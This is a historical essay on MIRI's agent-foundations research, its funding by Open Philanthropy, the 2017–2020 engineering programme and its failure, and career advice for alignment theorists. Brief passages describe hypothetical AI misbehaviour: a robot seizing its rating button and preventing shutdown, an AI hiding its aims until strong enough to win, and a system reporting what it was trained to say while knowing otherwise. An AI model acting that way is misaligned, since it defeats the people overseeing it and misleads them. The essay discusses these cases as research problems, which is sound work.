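Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year but gave MIRI $500,000 for one year despite its "strong reservations" about the research, mainly because it was unsure of its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the subject for years when almost nobody else did, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about it longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. If the work was better than it looked, few other funders would support it.

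Several other reasons had little to do with the agenda. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI in depth as early as 2001, had helped to start other useful projects, and had just begun machine learning research that the reviewers might like better. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some payment for it. But Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some AI researchers off the whole subject, and that nearly all of MIRI's staff lacked hands-on experience of machine learning.

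Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving MIRI any amount up to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because that would "most accurately signal our attitude", and it expected to offer similar amounts to some of the stronger academics in the field. The grant was substantial, since MIRI spent about $2 million a year, but it did not create the jobs that a $1.5 million grant would have.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought MIRI increased the number of people working on AI safety, generally without drawing them away from places where they would probably do more good, "such as top AI labs". So in 2016 the field's largest funder already guessed that people who could work on safety at a leading AI company should do that rather than work at MIRI. It said this was mostly intuition, because the companies had not yet shown what safety research they would produce.

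### Dewey's estimate

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts in more detail, and Dewey did so the following year in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for HRAD, but the arguments didn't persuade them or capture MIRI's views very well. He therefore returned to the simple argument that people who build powerful AI without a satisfying account of how it should reason will make mistakes, some of them catastrophic.

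He agreed that the existing ideal theories of reasoning were unsatisfactory, that people would eventually be unable to intervene in what certain AI systems did, and that some design mistakes would be disastrous. He also agreed that everyone should be very worried if there were no description of an advanced system that justified confidence in it. He granted that basic science had an outstanding record, and that people like Maxwell and Turing had found important truths by pursuing things that puzzled them. But he doubted that HRAD would produce a description that justified such confidence.

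Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. HRAD aims at a set of axioms that completely describe some aspect of good reasoning, and he could not find a case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The obvious candidates were Solomonoff's theory of induction and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's theory to choose its actions. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but MIRI was claiming much more for HRAD than inspiration.

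He also thought that engineers would have to approximate any such theory to run it, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Even if someone managed to describe a neural network as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, they might learn nothing about how the network could fail. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility, now much less likely, that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of his day.

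Dewey's next concern was that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and lack of academic ties could explain this. MIRI's decision theory was a good example in favour of that explanation, because he was fairly sure it was an important advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. However, a small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously agreed with him, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who vouched for HRAD. Other MIRI topics had caught on, with researchers and students at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley publishing papers on how to specify values and how to build systems that accept correction.

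Because of these two concerns, he thought that if HRAD matured and little other alignment research took place, there was about a 20% chance it would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time they could build advanced AI.

But Dewey was about 75% confident that some of the other alignment research under way was more promising. He had in mind an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorse. It could also learn to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or the stakes were high. It would not need a perfect model of human values, because even with a vague one it could recognize that its users don't want to die or be manipulated.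 Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory caused problems, some of them would show up in weaker systems first, although he admitted that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

This brought his credence in HRAD down to about 10%, the figure he thought mattered for decisions. He gave no formula, but if HRAD could help only in the 25% of cases where the rival approach disappointed, and the two questions were independent, the figure would be 5%. His higher figure makes sense because he thought that parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary for learning from humans to work reliably. He also respected MIRI's researchers and their record, so he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%.

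Developers have since followed Dewey's hunch more closely than MIRI's. They train language models on human writing and on people's judgments of the models' answers. But they also reward models for reaching correct results by whatever reasoning works, which weakens the safeguard he was counting on.

He thought a 10% chance was too large to ignore. If HRAD mattered, Open Philanthropy's money would make a large difference, because few others would pay for it. But he expected most of the value of current grants to come from drawing more people who understood both machine learning and AI risk into the field, and HRAD was poor at that. He wanted enough HRAD research for people to find out if it was more important than it seemed, and thought MIRI's existing size was about right for this. He was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

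### Replies to Dewey

In a comment under Dewey's essay, Soares accepted it as a decent summary of MIRI's reasons but changed the emphasis. He worried about early choices that look minor but cause trouble for decades, like the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which is still a major source of security holes. He did not think an advanced AI would have to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely mean only that the system didn't work. It might also leave the system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it, though they might be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

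He also thought that Dewey had used the wrong precedent. AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers were already using. He preferred to compare HRAD to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which people apply all the time without building an ideal reasoner. When Dewey asked for an example of a failure that some HRAD topic would prevent, Soares said that topics and failures usually didn't match one-to-one, and that better understanding would help with many failures at once. This position is coherent, but it gives researchers little to aim at and sceptics nothing definite to check.

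Other commenters criticised the comparison with learning from humans. One suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because it was newer and had attracted less criticism. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise than MIRI's because he was already writing code, and that most of its known problems would also affect MIRI's. The same critic pointed out that all four advisors in the 2016 review either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment, and that two of them worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Another commenter answered that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach. The critic then named several other people who might have served as advisors. The objection has some force, because shared assumptions about machine learning could have lowered the assessment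 of HRAD without anyone noticing.

One commenter argued that the case for HRAD would be stronger if powerful AI arrived suddenly, since developers might get only one attempt and would need to have the fundamentals right. If AI improved gradually, they could test each system and correct their methods as they went. Someone else objected that even a slowly improving AI might hide its aims until it was strong enough to win.

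Another commenter concluded from Dewey's 10%, as Dewey had not, that "as many as are available" should work on something with a 10% chance of being essential to a good outcome. Dewey was deciding where a funder's next dollar should go, and he had other good projects to fund. A mathematician with no gift for machine learning has fewer alternatives, and could accept all of Dewey's estimates and still choose HRAD.

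### Four cases for HRAD

The exchange between Dewey and Soares suggests that they were not always defending and attacking the same claim. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, went through the published debate and found four different cases for the research:

| Case | What it claims | Do Dewey's doubts about formalisms apply? |
|---|---|---|
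| Incidental utility | HRAD teaches people something useful for safety, whether or not other research matters more. | Hardly. Dewey himself wanted some HRAD research to continue. |
| Deconfusion | People cannot align advanced AI while they are confused about what agents and reasoning are. Even an imprecise theory may be enough to help. | Only in part, since this case does not need a complete set of axioms. |
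| Precise specification | Researchers can find a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up. | Yes. |
| Prediction | Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will act, including one made from a neural network. | Yes. |

The last two cases differ in which designs the theory has to cover. To specify a system precisely, it only has to cover one design, which the builders may choose for its clarity. To predict any agent, it has to cover whatever a company builds. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to assume that MIRI did. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did argue for it.

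Rice and Manheim classify Dewey's criticism as a reply to the precise specification argument, because he doubted that even an exact theory would be useful to engineers, but they note that it could equally be read as a reply to the prediction argument. MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, and Rice and Manheim quote Soares's comment to Dewey as an example. Dewey's 25% estimate, which concerns axioms and formalisms, therefore only partly addressed MIRI's case. MIRI had encouraged this misreading by stating its goal as a complete and principled description of a reasoner.

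Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized deconfusion on the grounds that an imprecise theory is useful only for things built directly on it. A loose theory of psychology may help a teacher, for example, but cannot support a theory of whole economies. He argued that HRAD has to be applied to machine learning before it can be applied to advanced AI, which is too many steps for a loose theory. Richard Ngo replied that people can also reduce their confusion by studying machine learning or psychology.

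Dewey's other argument counts against all three stronger cases for HRAD. Each is a case that alignment is impossible without HRAD, so each fails if learning from humans, or any other approach, is enough. By Rice and Manheim's formula, HRAD is promising as a priority if AI safety matters, research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the stronger cases holds. Dewey was about 75% confident in an alternative, which would have been a reason to prioritize other work even if he had misunderstood HRAD entirely.

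### Covering different assumptions

The argument from incidental utility still holds after all of this, and it leads to the argument for a portfolio. AI safety research in 2016 had to make assumptions about how AI would develop, and nobody knew which would hold. The field could therefore support several approaches that relied on different assumptions. Rice and Manheim found that most people in the debate agreed on this, whatever they thought of HRAD.

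One of the advisors had made a version of this argument in the Open Philanthropy reviews. This advisor thought the assumptions behind the HOL paper were moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but that the case for the paper's relevance was significantly stronger if they held. These considerations roughly cancelled out, so the advisor rated the paper about as promising as other proposals in the field.

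The argument is sound, but it does not show how much of a portfolio should go to HRAD. That depends on how many people already work on HRAD and how plausible its assumptions still are. In 2016 the argument justified keeping a small group working on HRAD, but it was never a reason for most newcomers to join.

### Why the funder came back with more

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the previous annual amount and close to the amount it had declined to give a year earlier.

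It gave two main reasons. First, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field, who also cared about AI safety, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made several more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer risked looking like a special endorsement.

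Neither reason shows that the research would make AI safer. One was that a well-qualified reader admired a theorem, which is evidence of quality, and the other concerned the funder's reputation. Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because the research was so different from everyone else's. This is the portfolio argument again, and it is compatible with Dewey's 10%.

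Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries, including those of research engineers, whom it had little need for under its original agenda.

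## 2017–2020: MIRI's engineering programme and its failure

The engineers were part of a change that MIRI had begun before the 2017 grant. In July 2016, two months before releasing logical induction, MIRI announced that about half of its research time would go to a second agenda (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out that agenda, which covered eight problems that developers might face if very capable AI developed from the machine learning of the time.

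In a MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor said the agenda assumed that future systems would look like more powerful versions of present ones, that they would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building systems to carry out limited tasks would be a good idea. She wasn't confident of all three assumptions, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. The first two come close to the conditions under which Open Philanthropy's advisors expected MIRI's older work to be useless, so the agenda gave MIRI some protection if the advisors were right.

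### The machine-learning agenda

Taylor imagined a robot that learns to make sandwiches from a person's ratings. A capable enough robot would get the highest ratings by taking the rating button and pressing it itself. Even if the developers solved that problem and the robot's only goal was to have a sandwich in the room, a plan with a 99.9% chance of working could still be improved by making sure that nobody switches the robot off. One of the eight problems was to define "mild optimization", in which a system stops looking for better plans once it has one that is good enough.

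Another was to build a classifier that notices when its training examples don't settle a new case. A program that has seen only house cats and dogs can't know whether people would call a lion a cat. Under an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, the program keeps all the models that have done well so far and asks a person whenever those models disagree by more than a set margin. It needs to ask few questions if it is choosing among a small number of models or among simple linear ones. But one of the models has to be true, and Taylor pointed out that the real universe won't be among a system's hypotheses, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the system.

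The agenda did not last long. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI called it "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and the researchers working on it moved to other projects. One likely difficulty was that nobody could say what a solution would look like. Theorists working on logical uncertainty had a list of properties to aim for, but it is hard even to state "wants the sandwich without wanting to stop people" as a theorem.

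### New foundations for AI

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that its senior staff now expected human-level AI somewhat sooner. They were impressed that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the best players without any major new idea. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that human-level AI would not arrive by 2035. MIRI planned to explore some new research directions, keep that work private until at least late 2017, and hire software engineers.

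MIRI explained the aim in its *2018 Update*. Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a neural network's numbers to improve its score. This can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how it works or what it is trying to do. MIRI compared the danger to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. It wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easy to understand and align from the start. It did not expect its methods to match machine learning on speed or cost, or to classify images any time soon.

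The researchers built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with fans of abstract mathematics. They could quickly check whether a program passed the language's consistency checks or whether they had a proof. MIRI thought this made the work much easier to staff. Until then, it had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. Now it wanted people as good as Google's better programmers, and they didn't need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. This meant MIRI could now offer a significant number of jobs to research contributors.

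MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It could pay for this because it had raised $5.8 million in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight people by the end of 2019, and that a ninth, due to start in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20. Most of the hires came through all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists, which lasted four and a half days. Annual spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019.

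### Keeping the results private

MIRI also decided to keep most of its results inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. It worried mainly that a theory of how to build aligned systems might help people build powerful ones. Some discoveries, such as interval arithmetic, carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic makes a computer return an upper and a lower bound instead of one rounded number, which tells users how large the error could be but doesn't speed up any calculation. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat by itself. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

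MIRI had other reasons for the policy. Researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about where an idea might lead. MIRI also thought its early ideas were of little use to anyone else. It compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which physicists no longer needed once James Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into a few equations.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get feedback and raise money. Raising money does seem to have become harder. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,000, short of the $1 million it had hoped for. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors disagreed with the policy or felt they could no longer judge MIRI's work. MIRI also blamed cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law, among other things, and didn't know which mattered most.

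The policy and the low priority of writing could leave theorists outside MIRI waiting for results on problems they were working on themselves. In the 2018 update, for example, Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem while working on the new directions. He no longer spent much time on papers, so he said one would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

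### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, Soares reported "steady progress" but was disappointed at how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions instead of producing exciting results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published his conclusion that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

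MIRI gave up on the programme partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a project too slow to meet it should be replaced by one with a real chance. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including moving staff out of the city during the pandemic.

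After the programme failed, MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about other people's approaches to alignment. They said that whatever MIRI tried next would probably not resemble those approaches.

### What MIRI kept

The decision concerned only the directions MIRI had started in 2017, though some readers took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that it was scaling back "these research directions", meaning those described in the 2018 update. That update had also said that the older problems were still a major focus, and the researchers working on them carried on. Most of their work was private as well, but MIRI named two public projects as the year's most interesting.

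The first was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent draws a fixed line between the agent and its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats that line as one of many ways to divide the same situation. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each state the environment could be in, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The theory describes how these tables relate to one another. A corporation can be the agent in one table and its sales department the agent in another. A person who has made a promise has fewer options than before, and so counts as a part, or "subagent", of the person who had not yet promised. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild hoped the theory would help with questions such as how much damage a misaligned part can do to the whole.

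The second was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, developed with Alex Appel. It deals with the flaw that Taylor found in "Knows What It Knows" learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner divides its belief among complete descriptions of the world, and its guarantees usually depend on one of them being true. An infra-Bayesian learner can use incomplete hypotheses, such as "every other digit is a 0", which leaves the remaining digits unspecified. It then chooses the plan that does best in the worst case its hypothesis allows.

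*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which the pair posted as Diffractor and Vanessa, uses a coin-flipping example to show that learning from evidence is harder under this rule. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two schemes will pay it. The first pays $1 for naming the side that came up. The second pays 50 cents if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says, but if it lands heads, it pays $1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". An agent that always says "tails" expects at least 50 cents under either scheme, while one that always names the right side could expect as little as 25 cents. But once the coin has landed heads, either answer could earn nothing, so an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to prefer "tails". An infra-Bayesian agent also takes into account what each scheme would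 have paid if the coin had landed tails, so it still says "tails".

Progress since then has been slow. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept learning agent of this kind, almost six years after the original posts, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It did better in the worst case than standard agents, but only on very simple decision problems. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a version of the learning problem that a computer can solve efficiently, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient method for those almost certainly doesn't exist. Neither result can yet help anyone align a large neural network.

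### A career without publications

Aryal's group had 14 members, most of them at universities, and a mentor. They could build on infra-Bayesianism because Kosoy and Appel had published it. Nobody outside MIRI could do the same with the Haskell work, and people who left in 2020 had little research they could show to an employer. MIRI did not list this among the policy's drawbacks. It would have hurt academic mathematicians most, since universities judge applicants by their publications, while experienced programmers could probably go back to industry.

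The policy had exceptions. In 2020, Evan Hubinger, who had joined MIRI the year before, published a survey of 11 proposals for building safe AI and mentored two newcomers.

Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* is the most useful account for anyone considering such a job. He wrote that MIRI left him feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. People there assumed that "something would happen" if they found something good enough, but he never knew what. He also thought that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback public research gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed, and he still thought some work, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities, should stay private. This is one person's experience, but secrecy probably does more harm in theoretical research than elsewhere, because feedback is already scarce there.

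### What the failure says about theory

Most of the new staff were programmers, but they were trying to replace existing machine-learning methods rather than do empirical alignment research, so their failure is almost no evidence about the value of running experiments on existing models. MIRI described its work as an extension of agent foundations, and thought that people who weren't excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the programme either. But the failure was not a clean test of theory, because it could have had several causes. If the underlying theory was wrong, that would count against MIRI's way of thinking in general. If the problem was too hard, other attempts to find principled foundations for AI may fail too. If MIRI carried out the work badly, theorists have little to learn from it. Soares couldn't tell which it was, and outsiders have much less to go on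 because the work is unpublished.

The failure is better evidence about the risks of such jobs. MIRI had hoped that hiring engineers would let it use more money to make conceptual progress. It more than tripled its spending in three years, but its leaders lost confidence in the direction they had set. The contributors' jobs depended on that confidence, and some of them had to leave although nobody had shown that they did their work badly. A newcomer who joins a theoretical project as a contributor therefore depends on the judgment of its leads, and should find out before joining what they would accept as a sign of failure.

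Soares's point about the deadline applied at least as strongly to agent foundations, which MIRI had considered harder to speed up, but MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team until 2024.

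## 2016–2023: Career guides make machine learning the default

While MIRI's engineers looked for a replacement for machine learning, other researchers had started running safety experiments on it, and career advisers began sending people to join them. Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, a month before MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, which can happen when developers give a system the wrong objective or take too little care over how it learns. They described five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately, including how to stop a system from doing needless damage on the way to its goal and how to let it explore without making a mistake it can't undo.

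All four of the advisors who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year were among the six authors, so the paper is a good guide to the kind of research they preferred. The paper gave anyone who wanted to run alignment experiments a list of problems to start from, in terms a machine-learning student would recognise. In June 2017 80,000 Hours published a career review of machine-learning PhDs.

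### Two routes in 2018

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, interviewed a member of DeepMind's small safety team for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Leike had started out in theory, doing his PhD under Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, the ideal agent that Dewey and Soares had disagreed about the year before. He then went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because he expected to continue with theory, but he left for DeepMind about six months later. He had decided that empirical research was more valuable, since few people had explored it and progress seemed easier. He thought people should still do theory, but he found it harder.

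He described a recent experiment in which his team and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Because a good backflip is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise, a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one each time. A neural network learned to score the robot's movements by predicting these choices, and the robot learned to maximise the score. If people stopped giving feedback too early, the robot could drift into strange movements that the network had never seen but still scored highly.

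Jessica Taylor's example of a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs raises much the same problem. Taylor wanted a general solution, and MIRI soon moved on to other work. Leike's team could observe the failure and see what caused it.

Leike advised studying computer science and mathematics, choosing harder courses, publishing a paper early, and finding a supervisor with plenty of time rather than a famous one. He then recommended a machine-learning PhD, because the field was shortest of people with that training. When Wiblin asked about other technical approaches, Leike mentioned highly reliable agent design, for which he thought the right background was probably a PhD in logic. He said the shortage there was much less severe, and predicted that many of the technical safety researchers of the next few years would come from machine learning. That prediction was correct, but Leike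 was also recruiting, and he ended the interview by asking people who were really good at machine learning to come and work at DeepMind.

*ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2018, described a much quicker route for software engineers who wanted to join a safety team without a PhD. Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google's AI research group Google Brain, wrote it with 80,000 Hours. Its starting premise was that abstract mathematics is not the best way to tackle every safety question. Under its criteria, applicants needed a technical degree or comparable experience, and had to be good enough to pass a Google software engineering interview. Its estimate for anyone new to machine learning was at least 200 hours of learning to write and debug the algorithms.

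Their main example was Daniel Ziegler, a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. In January 2018 he asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what he should learn. He and a housemate then spent about six weeks full-time on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. They read 20 to 30 papers and wrote their own versions of a handful of algorithms, spending two to ten days on each and testing them on simple games. OpenAI then hired Ziegler, who had dropped out of a PhD that 80,000 Hours estimated might have taken six years.

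The guide also listed MIRI among the employers that wanted software engineers without machine-learning experience. MIRI was hiring them for its 2017 research directions, so an engineer who took the advice could have joined a project that MIRI gave up two years later. Ziegler, by contrast, was the first author of a 2019 paper that used people's preferences to train language models, much as Leike's team had trained the robot. AI companies have since adopted the method widely.

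The hiring bar for engineers was high but attainable. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey, who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, says that someone with a couple of years' experience as a Google engineer and an interest in AI had a fair chance of getting a research engineering job at a top company.

### Larger models and more employers

OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. They could write fluent text, and OpenAI had improved them mostly by training larger networks on more data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) revised the list of research problems in response to such large models. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The new list covered making systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, steering what systems do,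 and reducing the hazards of deploying them. New employers had also appeared, including the AI company Anthropic and the research nonprofit Redwood Research, which both ran experiments, and ARC, which did theory.

By November 2021, 80,000 Hours was advising readers that the first step was usually a PhD in machine learning at a good school (Benjamin Todd, *AI Safety researcher career review*, 2021). To help readers judge their fit, Todd first asked whether they had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning. He mentioned neuroscience and social science as other ways in, but not mathematics, which 80,000 Hours had listed together with computer science in 2015.

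He described MIRI as having "an unconventional perspective and research agenda relative to the other labs". MIRI was still among the ten organisations on his recommended list, along with ARC, but Todd gave no separate advice to theorists. (80,000 Hours edited the review later, since it refers readers to a guide from 2022, so the list may be slightly newer than its date.)

Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) treated theory as a career in its own right. Rogers-Smith had no strong view on whether theoretical or empirical work was more valuable, and thought most people in the field saw good work to do in both. He therefore told readers to choose mainly by personal fit. He advised people to consider theory if they loved it and had, or could get, a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

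He split theory into mathematical work, which produces theorems, counterexamples and new frameworks, and conceptual work, where arguments are rarely conclusive and researchers rely more on judgment. He gave logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as examples of mathematical work, and MIRI's agent foundations programme as an example of conceptual work.

Rogers-Smith could say little about how to get into either, and his section on theory contains the phrase "I don't really know" four times. He found no established organisations with projects ready for newcomers, only academics, independent researchers on grants, MIRI, ARC and a few people at companies. As far as he knew, only ARC had jobs for theoretical research contributors, and he wasn't sure whether MIRI was hiring. He suggested a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science, preferably with a good supervisor whose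 field had some connection to alignment, and thought a theory PhD at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley would be a great option.

He also warned that theory was "much riskier" than machine learning. A theorist would build fewer skills that other employers wanted and have less credibility outside the alignment community. He still encouraged people who might be a good fit to test it.

### GPT-4 and Ngo's advice

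OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. A team at ARC, separate from its theorists, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities. Researchers could now study a real general-purpose AI system instead of an imagined one.

Two months later, Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote *AGI safety career advice* (2023). He told even theoretically minded people to learn to code and to work with models regularly. He had met many junior researchers who wanted to do conceptual research, and he advised them to assume that such research was useless until they turned it into code or theorems. He also thought mathematicians and physicists overestimated how much they had to learn before starting research on deep learning. In his view, first-year undergraduate mathematics was enough to start, and coding skill mattered much more.

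But Ngo also named alignment theory as one of the three most promising kinds of alignment research, along with scalable oversight (using powerful models to help people judge what models do) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how neural networks function internally). Within theory, he was most excited by Christiano's work at ARC, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Scott Garrabrant's various projects, the last two of which came from MIRI's tradition. He thought of MIRI itself as a handful of people pursuing their own interests, because its output had dropped significantly.

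Ngo argued for theoretical research on the grounds that scientific knowledge connects in unexpected ways. The motions of the stars once seemed unrelated to events on earth, and nobody could have guessed how much of biology the beaks of finches would help to explain. He wasn't optimistic that any of the theoretical directions he listed would work out, but thought even partial success could matter a great deal. He believed that success required exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory and subtle philosophical intuitions, so he could recommend the work to very few people.

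### Theory in the 2023 review

In 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of technical safety research as a career, which it said was based in large part on Rogers-Smith's guide. The original text is still available as *AI safety technical research career review*, and an updated version is online as of 2026.

80,000 Hours describes theory as reasoning about how future systems might behave. Theorists identify a property that would make a machine-learning algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that have it or for ways to check whether a system has it. 80,000 Hours adds that such algorithms will be useful in practice only if companies use them. That condition makes MIRI's hope of replacing machine learning from the ground up look especially ambitious.

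Theory has fewer jobs than empirical work, especially for contributors. 80,000 Hours names ARC as the main nonprofit with such jobs and mentions small groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It thinks most contributor roles are probably in universities, for example as PhD students on relevant projects. Theorists at companies often have a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science but don't always need one, while academics nearly always do. Another route is to lead empirical research first and move into theory later.

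The review offers three ways to judge one's fit for theory. The simplest is the test described earlier of whether you could have got into a top-ten PhD programme if you had aimed for one. 80,000 Hours calls this "a decent indication", and notes that many researchers in the field have such PhDs. The test is rough, since Rogers-Smith had written only of "a top PhD programme", and nobody can be sure how they would have done if they had planned their degree around getting into one. It also mostly measures how well someone solves clearly stated problems, whereas agent foundations needs people who can make vague problems precise.

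ARC's four criteria come closer to this:

- creativity, which a candidate might show by having ideas for solving open problems in the field;
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts;
- broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science;
- having thought a lot about alignment in particular.

The four criteria come from *ARC is hiring!*, an early 2022 job advertisement in which the Alignment Research Center listed them as signs of an especially good fit, not as requirements. ARC was open to people with no research background. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, from its next hiring round in summer 2023, ARC said that it now had concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and more need for people with a strong theoretical background, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Most of its successful candidates still have that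 background. ARC was now particularly keen to hire mathematicians who had never thought about alignment, even though they would have looked weak on the last of the four criteria.

The third way is to try the work. 80,000 Hours suggests spending perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic, then 10 to 100 hours trying to come up with new ideas about it. Its example is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may know the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by checking its answers against the camera, it may have learned to say what the camera shows. The task is to propose a training method that avoids this, then look for a case in which it fails. Mathematically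 minded readers can instead try an assignment that Michael Cohen, an Oxford graduate student, set at the end of a lecture.

Rogers-Smith had suggested about 50 hours of each. He told people not to conclude much from having little new to say, because the point was to find out whether they enjoyed the work and whether it felt productive. The 2023 review left out this caution, which is good advice, especially for agent foundations, where even researchers with years of experience may produce little in 50 hours.

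The review gives five examples of theoretical research:

- *Risks from learned optimisation in advanced machine learning systems* considers whether training could produce a network that pursues a goal of its own.
- *Eliciting latent knowledge* is ARC's report on the problem above.
- *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, also from ARC, looks for a rigorous way to reason about a system without a full proof.
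- *Discovering agents* proposes a test for which parts of a system count as agents, based on whether they would act differently if their actions had different effects.
- *Active reward learning from multiple teachers* asks which of several people a system should consult as it learns what they want.

*Discovering agents* can reasonably be counted as agent foundations, since it is about what an agent is. The other four are closer to machine learning.

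The 2023 review lists ARC, the Center on Long-Term Risk and MIRI as theoretical or conceptual organisations. It describes MIRI as one of the first groups to worry about the risks of machine intelligence, with a number of published papers. This description is almost the same as the one in Todd's review, and it does not cover what MIRI was doing in 2023.

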